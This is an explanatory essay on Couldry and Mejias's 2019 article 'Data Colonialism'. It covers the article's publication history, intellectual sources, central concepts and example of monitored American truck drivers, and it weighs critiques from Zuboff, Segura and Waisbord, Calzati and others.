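# "Data Colonialism" by Nick Couldry and Ulises A. Mejias (2019): its argument, its critics and its influence

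## The article and the debate it entered

In "Data Colonialism: Rethinking Big Data's Relation to the Contemporary Subject", Nick Couldry and Ulises A. Mejias (2019) argue that companies now turn everyday life into data and take that data for profit, much as European empires took land, resources and labour. They regard this as a new form of colonialism, not only a new phase of capitalism.

Both authors are media scholars. *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), their follow-up on regulation, lists Couldry's field as media, communications and social theory, at the London School of Economics, and Mejias's as communication studies, at the State University of New York at Oswego.

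Writers cite "Data Colonialism" as either a 2018 or a 2019 article. The London School of Economics received the accepted manuscript for its online repository on 30 July 2018, and the journal *Television & New Media* published the article on its website that September. The print version appeared in May 2019, in volume 20, number 4, pages 336–349, according to the British Library's record.

The article appeared in a special issue, "Big Data from the South", edited by Stefania Milan of the University of Amsterdam and Emiliano Treré of Cardiff University. Milan's research project, DATACTIVE (2018), announced it as the first article of the issue to come out. The issue shares its name with a network of scholars and activists that began in Cartagena, Colombia, on 15 July 2017, when about fifty people met for a day just before the annual conference of the International Association for Media and Communication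 Research. In *Big Data from the South*, their report on the day, Milan and Treré thank Couldry for his thoughts and tell readers to look out for his book with Mejias, then titled "Data, Capitalism, and Decolonizing the Internet". Couldry and Mejias had been working together since January 2016. By their account in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022), they first presented the work at that July conference.

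Milan and Treré (2019), who edited the issue, wrote in *Big Data from the South(s)* that most critics of big data took the rich Western democracies as their frame of reference, although most people live elsewhere. They called this habit "data universalism". Several contributors responded with cases from particular places: Monique Mann and Angela Daly wrote about Australia, Paola Ricaurte about resistance to gender violence in Mexico, and Jean-Marie Chenou and Carolina Cepeda-Másmela about a grassroots database of such violence in Argentina. Couldry and Mejias offered a general theory of what data extraction does to people in Europe, North America and China as much as in former colonies. Their article fits a little awkwardly in an issue whose editors distrusted theories meant to apply everywhere.

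### The ideas it draws on

*Datafication* is the conversion of activities and traits into data that someone can store, compare and analyse. Border officials datafy migrants when they enter them in a biometric database. The maker of a restaurant app does the same to its users, less visibly, when it logs where they had lunch. Milan and Treré also point to Aadhaar, India's identity database, which is the largest in the world.

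*Historical colonialism* means the seizure of land, resources and labour by European powers from about 1500 to the 20th century. Couldry and Mejias focus on how it began, with what they call the landgrab. Colonial rule ended in most places, but many of the hierarchies it built survived. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called these *coloniality*. In *Colonialismo digital*, a review of research on digital colonialism, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) follow the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who defines it as lasting patterns of power that grew out of colonialism and still shape culture, work, personal relations and the production of knowledge. The research they reviewed is itself an example, since researchers at institutions in the global North led 36 of the 51 studies.

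A claim of colonialism requires that someone is taking something, whereas a claim of coloniality can rest on the continuing effects of an old seizure, without a new one. Couldry and Mejias use both ideas, but their article takes its title from colonialism.

The *Global South* usually means the countries and peoples that colonialism and its aftermath put at a disadvantage. Milan and Treré use the term more broadly, for "a place of (and a proxy for) alterity, resistance, subversion, and creativity", and they find "countless Souths" inside the West too, wherever people suffer discrimination or fight injustice. They still think geography matters, since the location of cables and data centres follows old inequalities of power. The wide definition makes it easier to speak of colonialism when the person losing the data lives in a place like Ohio. It also ties the word less closely to the places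 that empires ruled, which later critics objected to.

The remaining idea is Karl Marx's "primitive accumulation". Capitalism needs owners who have money and workers who have nothing to sell except their labour. Marx argued that both groups came from an earlier, violent process that drove peasants off the land and plundered the colonies. In his analysis, this process was over by the time capitalism was established.

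The geographer David Harvey disagreed. He argued that accumulation by "predation, fraud, and violence" never stopped, and he renamed it *accumulation by dispossession* to avoid suggesting a distant past. It becomes prominent when investors hold more capital than they can invest profitably. They then look for assets that they can get very cheaply, or for nothing, and immediately use to make a profit. One of Harvey's examples is granting intellectual property rights over the genetic material of whole populations. A critic of the data industry would understandably find the idea useful, because it describes profiting from something taken from people rather than from work they do for wages.

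### Who used the term first

Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi used the term "data colonialism" before Couldry and Mejias, in the title of *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession* (2016), an article in the geography journal *Environment and Planning D*. Portland State University's record of the article gives the date 30 December 2015, days before Couldry and Mejias started work. Some reference works and papers nevertheless credit Couldry and Mejias with coining the term. Milan and Treré may have contributed to this mistake by writing in their introduction to the special issue that Couldry and Mejias "introduce the notion". Couldry and Mejias themselves credit Thatcher and colleagues with the "initial proposal" in the 2021 journal version of *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*.

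A good part of the later argument is already in the earlier article by Thatcher and colleagues. They begin by asking why data are worth so much in bulk when a single data point, such as a photograph of somebody's dinner on Instagram, is worth next to nothing. Acxiom, for example, a firm that sells personal consumer data, took in $1.1 billion in 2011. Thatcher and colleagues argue that the commodity known as "big data" exists only once a firm has used algorithms to link the photograph to the user's earlier posts, friends and movements, and to the same information about millions of other people. No user can do that linking alone, so the profit goes to whoever holds the whole collection.

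A firm gets the rights to hold users' data through a licence agreement. Nobody can use Google Maps, for instance, without accepting Google's terms of service and privacy policy. People rarely read such agreements, and they can refuse only by going without the service, which keeps getting harder. With one click, users give up control of their data. The firm then strips the data of context and sorts users into groups of consumers whose purchases it can predict. The people who produced the data have no access to the processed version.

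Thatcher and colleagues see this as an example of Harvey's dispossession, in which capital that has run short of profitable outlets expands into parts of life that nobody had sold before, such as looking for a date. They speak of a colonisation of the "lifeworld", the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's phrase for the spread of money and bureaucracy into everyday life.

The mechanism is plausible, though it depends heavily on the licence agreement. Couldry and Mejias note that people use these services partly because they enjoy them, and "dispossession" is a strong word for a trade in which the user gets something back. They reply that the trade is unequal, since the user gets restaurant tips and a sorted news feed while the firm gets an asset whose value the user cannot see or realise.

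Thatcher and colleagues could have made their argument with Harvey's theory alone. They added colonialism mostly to counter another metaphor, the internet as a frontier, which enthusiasts had long used. In 1993 the writer Howard Rheingold cheerfully reported that virtual communities had colonised his life, and in 2011 the consultancy McKinsey called big data the "next frontier" for innovation. Thatcher and colleagues reversed the metaphor, describing users' lives as the territory being colonised rather than users as the pioneers.

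Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016) offered data colonialism as "one metaphor" for data's place in society, one that brings out the imbalance of power, and said that they wrote from a Western perspective about Silicon Valley and its imitators. They hardly discuss actual colonies. The closest they come is a remark that frontier talk descends from Manifest Destiny, the 19th-century belief that the United States had a right to expand across the continent. The term comes from them, as does an early account of how data is taken. Couldry and Mejias added the claim that the term is not a metaphor, and drew on five centuries of colonial history to support it.

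### Older and neighbouring terms

The term "digital colonialism" is older than "data colonialism", and writers often treat the two as synonyms. Several trace the older term to Roberto Casati's *Contro il colonialismo digitale* (2013), in which Casati attacks the belief that any activity that can move to a digital medium should. As García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo point out, Casati's colonialism is connected to historical colonialism only by metaphor.

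They also found earlier uses closer to the present meaning. Leslie Regan wrote in 2000 about transnational companies with power over a global market and about the inequalities that digital technologies were widening. Two years later, in a study of Senegal, Melinda Robins asked whether the internet would change the status quo there or reproduce it. Robins was following Thomas McPhail, who published *Electronic Colonialism* in 1981.

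"Digital colonialism" now usually refers to who owns the technology and which countries depend on it. In one of the fuller statements of the idea, Michael Kwet (2019) defines it as domination through centralised ownership of software, hardware and network connections. He focuses on American firms in the Global South, particularly southern Africa. Data colonialism starts from what firms take from people's lives, wherever those people are. The two overlap when a foreign platform both runs a country's network and collects its users' data, but a person in California can be subject to data colonialism while hardly being subject to Kwet's digital colonialism. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo left "data colonialism" out of their search because they thought the two terms had distinct genealogies.

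Researchers in computing had also turned to colonial history before 2018. Couldry and Mejias start their survey of this work in 2010, when Lilly Irani, Paul Dourish and others proposed "postcolonial computing", a way of examining how histories and power relations shape the design of computer systems. In 2012 Dourish and Scott Mainwaring criticised a "colonial impulse" in the effort to put computers into everyday surroundings. In 2017, a year before Couldry and Mejias's article appeared, Antonio Casilli called for a "digital decolonial turn" in the study of online labour. In the same article he warned against calling every unequal relation between countries colonial, which is also one of the main objections to data colonialism.

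In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Nothias (2025) gives digital rights activists from the Global South much of the credit for so many people adopting the same word within a few years. These activists had been developing and popularising the idea over the previous decade. On this account, scholars in fields from law to anthropology arrived at similar frameworks at about the same time because they had common precedents and because activists had already put the idea into circulation. This makes it seem less important who coined which term.

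### The article and the book

Readers often confuse the article with *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias's 2019 book. The two share a thesis, but Couldry and Mejias cite them as separate works. The fourteen-page article outlines the argument, which the book develops at length. Two of the book's chapters contain much of the historical comparison and cover China as well as the West.

Couldry and Mejias put the claim most bluntly in the preface to their book, *The Costs of Connection*, where they write that there is "nothing metaphorical about the new era of coloniality". They concede that the means and scale of dispossession have changed since the conquest of Brazil, but argue that its function is still to acquire resources on a large scale from which someone can extract economic value. Critics of "data colonialism" may be responding to the article, the book or both, and an objection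 to a sweeping sentence in the book does not always apply to the article's shorter argument.

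## What data colonialism is and how it is said to work

In the article, Couldry and Mejias define data colonialism as the combination of historical colonialism's extractive practices with computing's methods of quantification. This definition describes how the taking works but gives little detail about what is taken. In *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Mejias defines it more fully as "an emerging order for the appropriation of human life", set up so that companies can keep extracting data from that life for profit.

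Couldry and Mejias use "data" more narrowly than usual, to mean information that passes into somebody else's infrastructure and that somebody intends to profit from. In *The Costs of Connection*, they exclude a shopping list written on paper but include the same list typed into Google's Keep app, most clearly once algorithms compare the lists of all Keep's users. This definition keeps the concept from covering every diary and notebook. It also assumes part of the conclusion, because if information has to serve profit to count as data, the claim that data serves profit is true by definition.

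American long-haul truck drivers illustrate the argument. They used to record their working hours in paper logs, which drivers and employers could easily falsify to get round the legal limits. In 2017 an electronic logging device became compulsory. Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, describes the results in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), an interview about her book on the industry. Since employers had to buy the device anyway, they also began measuring drivers' fuel use, braking and speed. Some trained a camera on the driver's face to check for fluttering eyelids. Other companies wanted the data too, for instance to sell drivers parking spots. By Couldry and Mejias's definition, the paper log was never data, but the electronic log fully became data once companies began using it for their own ends.

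### Making data look free for the taking

Couldry and Mejias begin with the slogan that data is the new oil. They take it from the World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011), a report produced with the consultancy Bain & Company and subtitled "The Emergence of a New Asset Class". They object that oil is in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, while data about a trucker's braking does not exist until somebody installs a device to record it. In their follow-up article on regulation, they add that the slogan makes data collection seem natural, so that people forget they could contest it.

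To explain how something comes to look like a natural resource, Couldry and Mejias borrow the idea of "cheap nature" from the environmental historian Jason Moore. Moore argues that capitalism has always relied on resources that are plentiful, easy to take from whoever has them, and used up without anyone counting the loss. Nature had to be made cheap, which required lawyers and philosophers to work out why it was available. One of their tools was *terra nullius*, the doctrine that certain land belonged to nobody, even when people were living on it. John Locke wrote in 1690 that "In the beginning all the World was America", meaning that it was all once open to whoever would put it to use.

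The legal scholar Julie Cohen (2018) similarly argues in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* that companies and the law treat personal information as a pool of materials that anyone may take, and also as raw, which gives a privileged position to whoever refines it. The business term "exhaust" has much the same effect. It implies that data is only a by-product of people's lives, so nobody owns it and nobody loses anything when a company collects it. Couldry and Mejias quote Google's announcement in January 2019, one day after a $57 million fine over its privacy practices, that data was more like sunlight than oil.

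Couldry and Mejias sort the justifications for taking data into social, practical and political ones. The social justification is that users are merely "sharing", which nobody would expect to be paid for. The practical one is that only corporations have the capacity to process so much data. Mejias paraphrases this as saying that we "don't have the knowledge and means" to use our own data and should get out of the way. The political one is that society as a whole will benefit, much as colonisers claimed to bring civilisation.

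The truckers heard the political justification, that the devices would keep exhausted drivers off the road, rather than the one about sharing. That is a good aim, and its resemblance to colonial rhetoric does not make it a pretext. But according to Phenomenal World's summary of Levy's findings, the devices appear to have reduced neither tiredness nor accidents, which counts against the justification in this case. Couldry and Mejias show convincingly that the excuses for data collection resemble colonial ones, but whether a particular excuse is false has to be settled case by case, and the article has little room for cases.

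### Who takes the data, and on what terms

Couldry and Mejias use the term *social quantification sector* for the firms that capture everyday acts as data for profit. It includes device makers, from Apple and Samsung to the manufacturers of internet-connected fridges, and the builders of platforms such as Facebook and WeChat. It also includes data brokers such as Acxiom, Equifax and China's TalkingData, which combine records from many places and sell the results. Couldry and Mejias also count firms that depend on processing data about social life, such as Netflix and Uber, as well as Palantir and Axon, which work in security and policing.

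This sector is very wide, and its boundary is unclear. A haulage company that monitors its drivers' eyelids presumably belongs to "the rest of business", which Couldry and Mejias place outside the sector but say increasingly depends on it. Yet in the truckers' case, the haulage company takes much of the data itself.

*Data relations* tie people to these firms. These are dealings between people and institutions, not links between pieces of data, and they are arranged so that someone can extract data and turn it into value. Couldry and Mejias expect them to become as ordinary as having an employer, and to form a second pillar of capitalism alongside labour relations.

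People mostly enter data relations by accepting terms of service. In their best-known comparison, Couldry and Mejias liken these terms to the *Requerimiento*, or "Requirement", which Spanish jurists and theologians drew up in 1513 for conquistadors to read aloud to the people they were about to conquer. Reading it out made the attack legal. The document stated, in Spanish, that God had created everyone and that the Spanish were carrying out God's will. As the Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* notes, the final section promised war and enslavement to listeners who refused to submit.

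In practice the reading was often a farce. The historian Lewis Hanke, quoted in PBS's *All the World is Human*, reports that captains read the text to trees and empty huts, or muttered it into their beards outside sleeping villages. Bartolomé de las Casas, the friar who denounced the conquest, could not decide whether to laugh or cry. The jurist who wrote it supposedly laughed when he heard how it was used, but still thought it valid if properly delivered.

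A terms-of-service page works in a similar way. In both cases, one side writes a document that the other cannot realistically understand, and a ritual (a reading then, a click now) gives it legal effect. The obvious difference is that the colonisers had an army. According to Pirogan's *Colonised by data* (2019), Couldry addressed this difference in a lecture in November 2018. He argued that historical colonialism came before industrial capitalism and had to impose itself by violence. Data colonialism can do without violence because it arrives in societies that capitalism has already organised for two centuries, where people are used to depending on companies for what they need. In their 2021 survey of the field, Couldry and Mejias add that historical colonisers also came to rely on other means once their rule had settled, including law and supposedly scientific data collection.

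This explains how the system can work without soldiers, but it does less to show that data colonialism resembles the historical kind for the people subjected to it. Someone who refuses Google's terms has to find another map, whereas a village that refused the Spanish faced slavery. The truckers fall in between, because a driver who refuses the device can't legally do most long-haul work and so would lose his living. Couldry and Mejias write mainly about corporations, but here the federal government made the device compulsory and companies built on it.

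Couldry and Mejias do not think a clearer contract would help. In the follow-up on regulation they turn to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who defended colonialism, because he was unusually frank about how it became lawful. He admitted that the conquests had not been legal in the ordinary sense. The conquerors took the land, and their "effective occupation" of it then became the basis of a new legal order. Couldry and Mejias argue that data companies likewise hold the data first and defend their right to it afterwards. On this view, consent to continuous monitoring is "beside the point", which is a serious problem for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation because it relies heavily on consent.

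### Three modes of extraction

The first way of extracting data is through platforms. Couldry and Mejias say that platforms "produce the social for capital", by which they seem to mean that social life on a platform takes place in a form that a company can already count. For example, when a person presses "like" on a photograph, the same act expresses her approval and records it, whereas telling a friend in a café that she likes the photograph leaves no record for anyone to sell.

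Another mode is data-driven logistics, the use of constant data flows to manage production and transport. It is decades older than social media, and Couldry and Mejias trace it to inventions such as the relational database, which let companies find patterns in records from many places. Managers now apply it to nearly every kind of work, and internet-connected products let them extend it to what customers do after a purchase. IBM has predicted that connected devices will "liquify whole industries", meaning they will become as easy to trade and extract value from as a financial market.

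Some people also choose to track themselves. The Irish novelist Sally Rooney kept fainting because she forgot to drink, so she got an app to remind her. She wrote that she had handed over "one of the essential functions of my body" to software. Others track themselves because an employer, an insurer or a benefits office requires it. Couldry and Mejias treat the two together because the data goes the same way in both cases. But Rooney was free to delete her app, and that freedom would matter a good deal to most people.

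The truckers are subject to both logistics and compulsory tracking. They also live in their cabs for days or weeks at a time, so a device meant for their working hours is also there while they rest.

### Why the authors do not call it labour

Couldry and Mejias use Marx to explain what kind of economy the taking of data supports. People have always worked, but at particular tasks, and an hour of weaving has little in common with an hour of ploughing. Under industrial capitalism, employers could buy either by the hour, so work also became an abstract quantity of labour with a price. Couldry and Mejias argue that data relations now make the rest of life abstract in a similar way. Chatting, sleeping and walking to the shops also have little in common, but as data they become entries that a company can compare, combine and sell.

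One view is that all these activities have become labour. The Autonomists, a Marxist current that began in Italy in the 1960s, argued something similar when they described society as a "social factory" in which capitalist work relations had spread far beyond the factory. Theorists of digital labour such as Christian Fuchs apply this idea to the internet and treat time on social media as unpaid work.

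Couldry and Mejias accept that Marx sometimes used "labour" broadly enough to cover nearly all human activity, but they think so broad a meaning hides the fact that companies now profit from activities people don't think of as productive, like looking at a friend's pictures. They compare everyday life to seed and manure instead of labour. In *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, Marx describes how a farmer might once have kept back part of the harvest and sown it the next year, without buying or selling it. As farming becomes capitalist, trade in seed and manure grows, and even a farmer who still sows his own seed enters it in the accounts as if he had sold it to himself. The seed does no work, but it has become an input with a price. Couldry and Mejias think ordinary social life is going through the same change.

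The comparison cleverly shows how a business can exploit something without employing anyone, but it also creates a difficulty that the labour theorists avoid. In the same manuscripts, Marx describes a linen maker who spends £80 on flax, machines and the like and £20 on wages, then sells the cloth for £120. By Marx's reckoning, the flax and machines transfer only their £80 cost to the cloth. The weavers add £40 and receive £20, and the remaining £20 is the capitalist's surplus. Seed is an input like flax. If data is too, then by Marx's accounting it creates no surplus, and the profit must still come from somebody's labour.

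Couldry and Mejias can answer this objection, since they describe their approach to theory as "eclectic" and never promise to follow Marx throughout. They could also reply that a raw material that costs almost nothing raises profits under any theory. That reply is sensible, but it relies on Moore's concept of cheap nature and makes the comparison with labour less important than it first appears.

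The trucking example favours Couldry and Mejias in that the employer records the fluttering of a driver's eyelids, which, unlike driving, is not labour. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the employer records the eyelids in order to manage the driving, and a labour theorist could fairly call this old-fashioned supervision with better instruments. The parking companies fit the seed comparison better, since they don't employ the drivers and only find a use for the record of where they go.

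Describing data production as work makes a wage the obvious remedy, and several writers have proposed that companies pay people for their data. Mejias asks readers to imagine that a company has hidden cameras all around them and, when they find out, offers to pay for the footage instead of removing the cameras. Someone short of money might accept, but in Mejias's view the payment would only make the arrangement look normal.

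### The harm to the person and the remedy

Companies usually deal with a person through what the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson called a *data double*, a profile put together from scattered records. The company compares this profile with millions of others to predict how the person will behave, and the person has to live with whatever the company decides from it. A truck dispatcher, for example, can rank drivers by their braking and fuel use, and use the figures to dispute a driver's own account of how tired he is. Couldry and Mejias point out that much of the data behind such judgements consists of patterns across large groups rather than information about any one individual. Laws that protect "personal data" therefore prevent only part of the harm.

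Couldry and Mejias see a deeper injury that would remain even if every judgement were accurate and fair. They argue that freedom requires the "minimal integrity" of the self, some space that is securely one's own. They borrow from Hegel the idea that freedom is being "with oneself in the other", or remaining oneself while bound up with other people. Someone who carries a tracker is always in the company of whoever receives the data. Knowing that the data might be used against them is harmful, but on this view the tracking does damage even if the data is never used that way.

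Levy's interviews give this some support. Many truckers had chosen the job to avoid close supervision, and they told Levy that the monitors in their cabs made them feel like "criminals or children". Younger drivers objected less, having never worked without the monitors. Couldry and Mejias would probably say that these drivers have come to see tracking as natural, as their theory predicts. That may be true, but if complaints and the lack of complaints both support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

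Couldry and Mejias make an even stronger claim, that a life open to continuous tracking is always dispossessed, but they assert this more than they argue for it. Rooney got something she badly needed from her app, and a diabetic who wears a glucose sensor gets far more. Both may have given up something valuable. But to show that they are dispossessed, one would have to say what they lost and why the benefit does not make up for it, and an argument about the concept of the self can't do that alone.

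Quijano, the theorist of coloniality, called for an "epistemological decolonization", which meant giving up the assumption that Europe's way of knowing the world was the only rational one. As a remedy for data colonialism, Couldry and Mejias want people to give up a similar assumption, that continuously collecting data from everyone is simply the rational way to run a society. They say explicitly that this does not mean rejecting all data collection. They also doubt that individual gestures such as deleting an app will achieve much. Mejias hopes for alliances with the labour and environmental movements, and thinks that even privileged people can learn from those who have resisted colonialism for centuries.

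The article offers no test for telling acceptable data collection from the colonial kind, so it leaves open whether, for example, truckers should keep the record of their hours but lose the eyelid camera. In chapter six of their book, Couldry and Mejias defend people's right to decide what data others collect about them and why. That sounds rather like the consent they elsewhere call beside the point, unless they mean that people should decide together instead of clicking one by one. For truckers, deciding together would presumably mean bargaining through a union. About 60 percent of the industry belonged to one in the early 1970s, but unionised long-haul drivers are now hard to find, and Levy met no trucker who seemed excited about collective action. Levy proposes paying drivers for all the hours they work, so that they have less reason to drive while exhausted and their employers have less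 reason to monitor their eyes.

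## Colonialism or capitalism: the authors' case and the objections

One could easily tell the truckers' story without mentioning colonialism. Companies under capitalism routinely monitor their workers and look for new sources of profit, so Couldry and Mejias need to show that colonialism explains something about data that capitalism alone does not.

### The case for colonialism

Couldry and Mejias base their comparison on what colonialism did rather than what it looked like. The conquest of the Americas gave a few European powers an enormous stock of land, minerals and labour, on terms those powers set themselves. Couldry and Mejias argue that data extraction does the same with everyday life, even though it uses apps rather than ships and muskets.

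European powers were seizing land and people long before industrial capitalism existed, and what they took helped to build it. In their 2021 survey of the field, Couldry and Mejias rely on the historian Sven Beckert, who argues that slavery and colonialism were "not aberrations in the history of capitalism" but central to it. Beckert says that all-encompassing control of workers had its first great success on the cotton plantations of the American South. A history of capitalism that begins with the factory therefore leaves out the source of its cotton and some of its management methods. Couldry and Mejias think that beginning the history of data with Silicon Valley is a similar mistake. They also argue from this history that, if the first landgrab prepared the way for industrial capitalism, the capture of data may be preparing the way for a new stage of capitalism.

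Couldry and Mejias claim that taking data is itself a seizure "on a par with the landgrab". They also accept the weaker claim that colonialism influenced the technology business, which few critics of data colonialism would deny. Free Basics, Facebook's free internet service in Africa and elsewhere, may well benefit from inequalities that empires created.

The long view also lets Couldry and Mejias treat China and the West as two centres of one global change, whereas a theory about how American firms went wrong explains little about WeChat or TalkingData. But China took no part in the landgrab that began with Columbus, so its data industry can be linked to colonialism only by a shared method.

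The case is strongest in its history and weakest in its prediction, which generalises from a single example. In their follow-up on regulation, Couldry and Mejias call colonialism the only precedent for such a shift in what businesses can exploit, although coal seems to be another. It is also unclear why the comparison should go back only to 1500. Jakob Linaa Jensen goes back to medieval feudalism in "Critiques of Data Colonialism", a chapter in Jarke and Bates's *Dialogues in Data Power* (2024). Feudal lords took serfs' labour and gave them some protection in return. Exchanging data for a free map looks at least as much like that bargain as like a conquest.

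### Why not just capitalism?

The main rival theory comes from Shoshana Zuboff, who calls the data business *surveillance capitalism*, an economy that uses human experience as free raw material for predicting and influencing behaviour. Couldry and Mejias could agree with that description, and Zuboff notes some parallels with colonial conquest. But they disagree with Zuboff about how deep the problem goes. They read Zuboff as describing a recent and deviant form of American capitalism, which society could rein in to make capitalism healthy again.

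Couldry and Mejias answer that the problem is much wider than a few "rogue surveillance capitalists". Firms now organise logistics, workplaces, transport and tourism around data, and reforming Google would leave most of that unchanged. They also object that Zuboff is concerned with the freedom of Americans and Europeans, and leaves out the centuries in which colonial powers ranked some peoples below others.

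The truckers' case supports them on the first point, since no reform of Google would remove the camera from a driver's cab. But this answers Zuboff's optimism, which many people who think capitalism explains the data industry don't share. A Marxist such as Christian Fuchs can explain the industry without blaming rogue firms, because Marxist theory treats exploitation as a normal part of capitalism.

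The sociologist Tressie Cottom poses a harder problem. Cottom uses the term "predatory inclusion" for the way platforms bring racialised groups into a system that goes on discriminating against them. Cottom explains this through *racial capitalism*, the idea that capitalism is organised through race, which covers much of what colonialism was supposed to add. Couldry and Mejias reply that Gargi Bhattacharyya, from whom Cottom takes the concept, traces racial capitalism back to the colonial pursuit of wealth. That is a fair point about origins, but it supports the case for coloniality rather than for a new colonialism.

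Couldry and Mejias want to look at data through both colonialism and capitalism, without asking anyone to choose between them, and they accept that landgrabs matter to capitalism too. The question is whether the colonial explanation adds enough to justify the problems that come with using the word "colonialism".

### Is the word literal?

Couldry and Mejias insist that they mean "colonialism" literally, unlike Thatcher and colleagues, and Lawfare's review of their later book also treats the term as literal. But García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo cite "Data Colonialism" as an example of metaphorical use in their review of 51 studies. They distinguish three uses of "digital colonialism". Metaphorical writers liken technology companies to colonisers. Sequential writers see a new stage of colonialism, in which companies have replaced empires. Continuist writers study how technology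 prolongs the domination of countries that empires once ruled.

The table gives the features by which they tell the uses apart, with the article added for comparison.

| | Metaphorical | Sequential | Continuist | The 2019 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloniser | Technology companies | Technology companies | Dominant powers | Technology companies |
| Colonised | Users | States and institutions | Formerly colonised countries | People everywhere |
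| Historical approach | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North–South approach | No | No | Yes | No |

Going by the table alone, the article fits the metaphorical and sequential uses about equally well. But the historical approach surely matters most, because Couldry and Mejias rest their argument on five centuries of history, which a metaphor doesn't need. They also describe a new phase of colonialism with new colonising powers, which is very nearly the definition of the sequential use. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo say that in the sequential use, North–South and East–West divisions no longer matter in the same way. They credit this idea to Muldoon and Wu (2023), but Couldry and Mejias had already written almost the same sentence in their article.

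Stranger still, the reviewers cite the 2021 survey under the continuist use, even though Couldry and Mejias defend the same theory there as in the article. The reviewers may have treated the article more hastily because, unlike the survey, it is not one of the 51 studies they reviewed.

García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo want metaphorical writers to say "data extractivism" instead. They want sequential writers to say "digital coloniality" and pay more attention to race. Couldry and Mejias would have to give up the word "colonialism" in either case.

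Denying that "colonialism" is a metaphor doesn't make data extraction literally colonial, because that depends on how colonialism is defined. Data extraction may be colonial if the word means that a few powers appropriate resources on a vast scale and invent a right to them, but not if it means that one people conquers and rules another's territory. Since the dispute is about a definition, no new facts about Google could settle it.

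### Colonialism without violence

In *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, a commentary on the special issue, Segura and Waisbord (2019) object that "colonialism is unthinkable without violence". They agree that data companies deny people's humanity by turning them into resources, but no army enforces the terms of service and nobody enslaves those who decline. They also think the comparison with the *Requerimiento* goes too far, because people in the Americas were not free to refuse conversion. They quote Couldry and Mejias's assurance that they intend no "loose analogies to the content or form" of historical colonialism, let alone to its violence, but find it hard to see how anyone can use the word and leave the violence out. They prefer the terms "data extractivism", "data exploitation" or "dataveillance".

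In 2021 Couldry and Mejias accepted that violence is a real difference but denied that it is decisive. They argued that colonisers had always used many methods but kept the same vision, in which a few people had a universal claim to the world's resources. In *Interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias by Teresa Numerico*, they answered a question about violence by saying that using TikTok obviously doesn't put anyone in the position of a slave on a plantation. They added that the new colonialism has not replaced the old one, whose effects continue.

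Colonisers also governed through law and science, but usually after an army had arrived, and the army stayed nearby. Couldry and Mejias write that the absence of violence today "merely confirms the multiplicity of means" by which dispossession can happen, but it confirms this only for someone who already believes that dispossession has happened.

The comparison with land makes that harder to believe. When a settler fences off a field, the people who farmed it lose it, but a person whose lunch location is recorded by a company still knows where she ate and can still tell others. Couldry and Mejias would say that she has lost something else, a space that is securely her own, and that the company has gained power over her. They may be right, but "landgrab" describes the company's gain much better than her loss.

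Both sides agree that Facebook doesn't use military force, so here too they are arguing about what "colonialism" means. Segura and Waisbord could keep nearly all of the account of data relations and call them data extractivism. They would mainly lose the claim about where data relations belong in history.

### One theory for the whole world

Milan and Treré used the phrase "data universalism" to warn against writing about data as though it worked the same way everywhere. They welcomed the idea of data colonialism, but other critics thought the warning applied to it. Monika Halkort, for instance, argued in 2019 that any analysis of data has to start from particular histories and places.

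Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, calls the theory essentialist, arguing that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism, the data sector and the self as if each had a fixed nature, and overlook the material history behind them. Calzati makes this criticism especially with regard to China, and proposes that datafication grows out of a complex network with its own logic, "abstracted digital rationality".

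China is a difficult case for the theory. Couldry and Mejias themselves contrast Silicon Valley, which wants profit, with the Chinese Communist Party, which wants control. A theory that defines data colonialism by profit can't easily cover both. The objection about the self also has some force, because Couldry and Mejias say that resistance should not rest on supposedly universal Western values, yet their own account of freedom relies on Hegel.

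Couldry and Mejias reply that a theory can describe a worldwide pressure without assuming that the pressure has the same result everywhere. Businesses and governments do promote datafication almost everywhere, and a critic who looked only at local cases could miss that. With this sensible distinction, they answer the complaint that any general theory is itself a colonising move, but they don't answer Calzati's complaints about the self and the data sector.

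Segura and Waisbord argue, more concretely, that companies and states determined to collect everyone's data would have connected everyone, but only 54.4 percent of people in Latin America used the internet in 2015, and new connections went mostly to the better-off. Latin American states had also never built large systems for gathering data about their populations, like those the data industry could build on in the North. Some indigenous groups choose to stay out, refusing to digitise their crafts and fabrics so that companies can't steal them.

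Couldry and Mejias answer that China went through intense datafication in less than half a century, and that American firms are extending internet access and offering machine learning to Latin American welfare systems. They could have added that empires were selective too, going first to places with silver or good land for sugar. How far and how fast data extraction spreads is a question of fact, and answering it requires more recent figures than those from 2015.

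### Race, land and knowledge

Catriona Gray, who writes about data and migration, objects in *More than Extraction* (2023) and a shorter piece, *Between Knowledge and Value*, that Couldry and Mejias's theory, though global in scope, leaves out much of what colonialism was. Gray describes colonialism as "far more than a single dynamic of appropriation". Colonies were also testing grounds for ways of governing people, and those ways have lasted.

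Irene Fubara-Manuel gives a good example in the chapter that Jarke and Bates published. William Herschel took the handprint of Rajyadhar Kōnāi, a road contractor in Bengal under British rule, in place of a signature on a deed, then sent it to Francis Galton, who later established the science of fingerprinting. Today the European Union stores asylum seekers' fingerprints in the EURODAC database. Britain makes people from its former colonies supply more data to prove who they are, although their parents might have been able to settle there on a colonial passport. People at a border are not offered terms of service to accept. The method itself came from a colony, so calling this colonial requires no analogy. But the state collects this data to control people, and Couldry and Mejias's theory is mainly about companies that collect it for profit.

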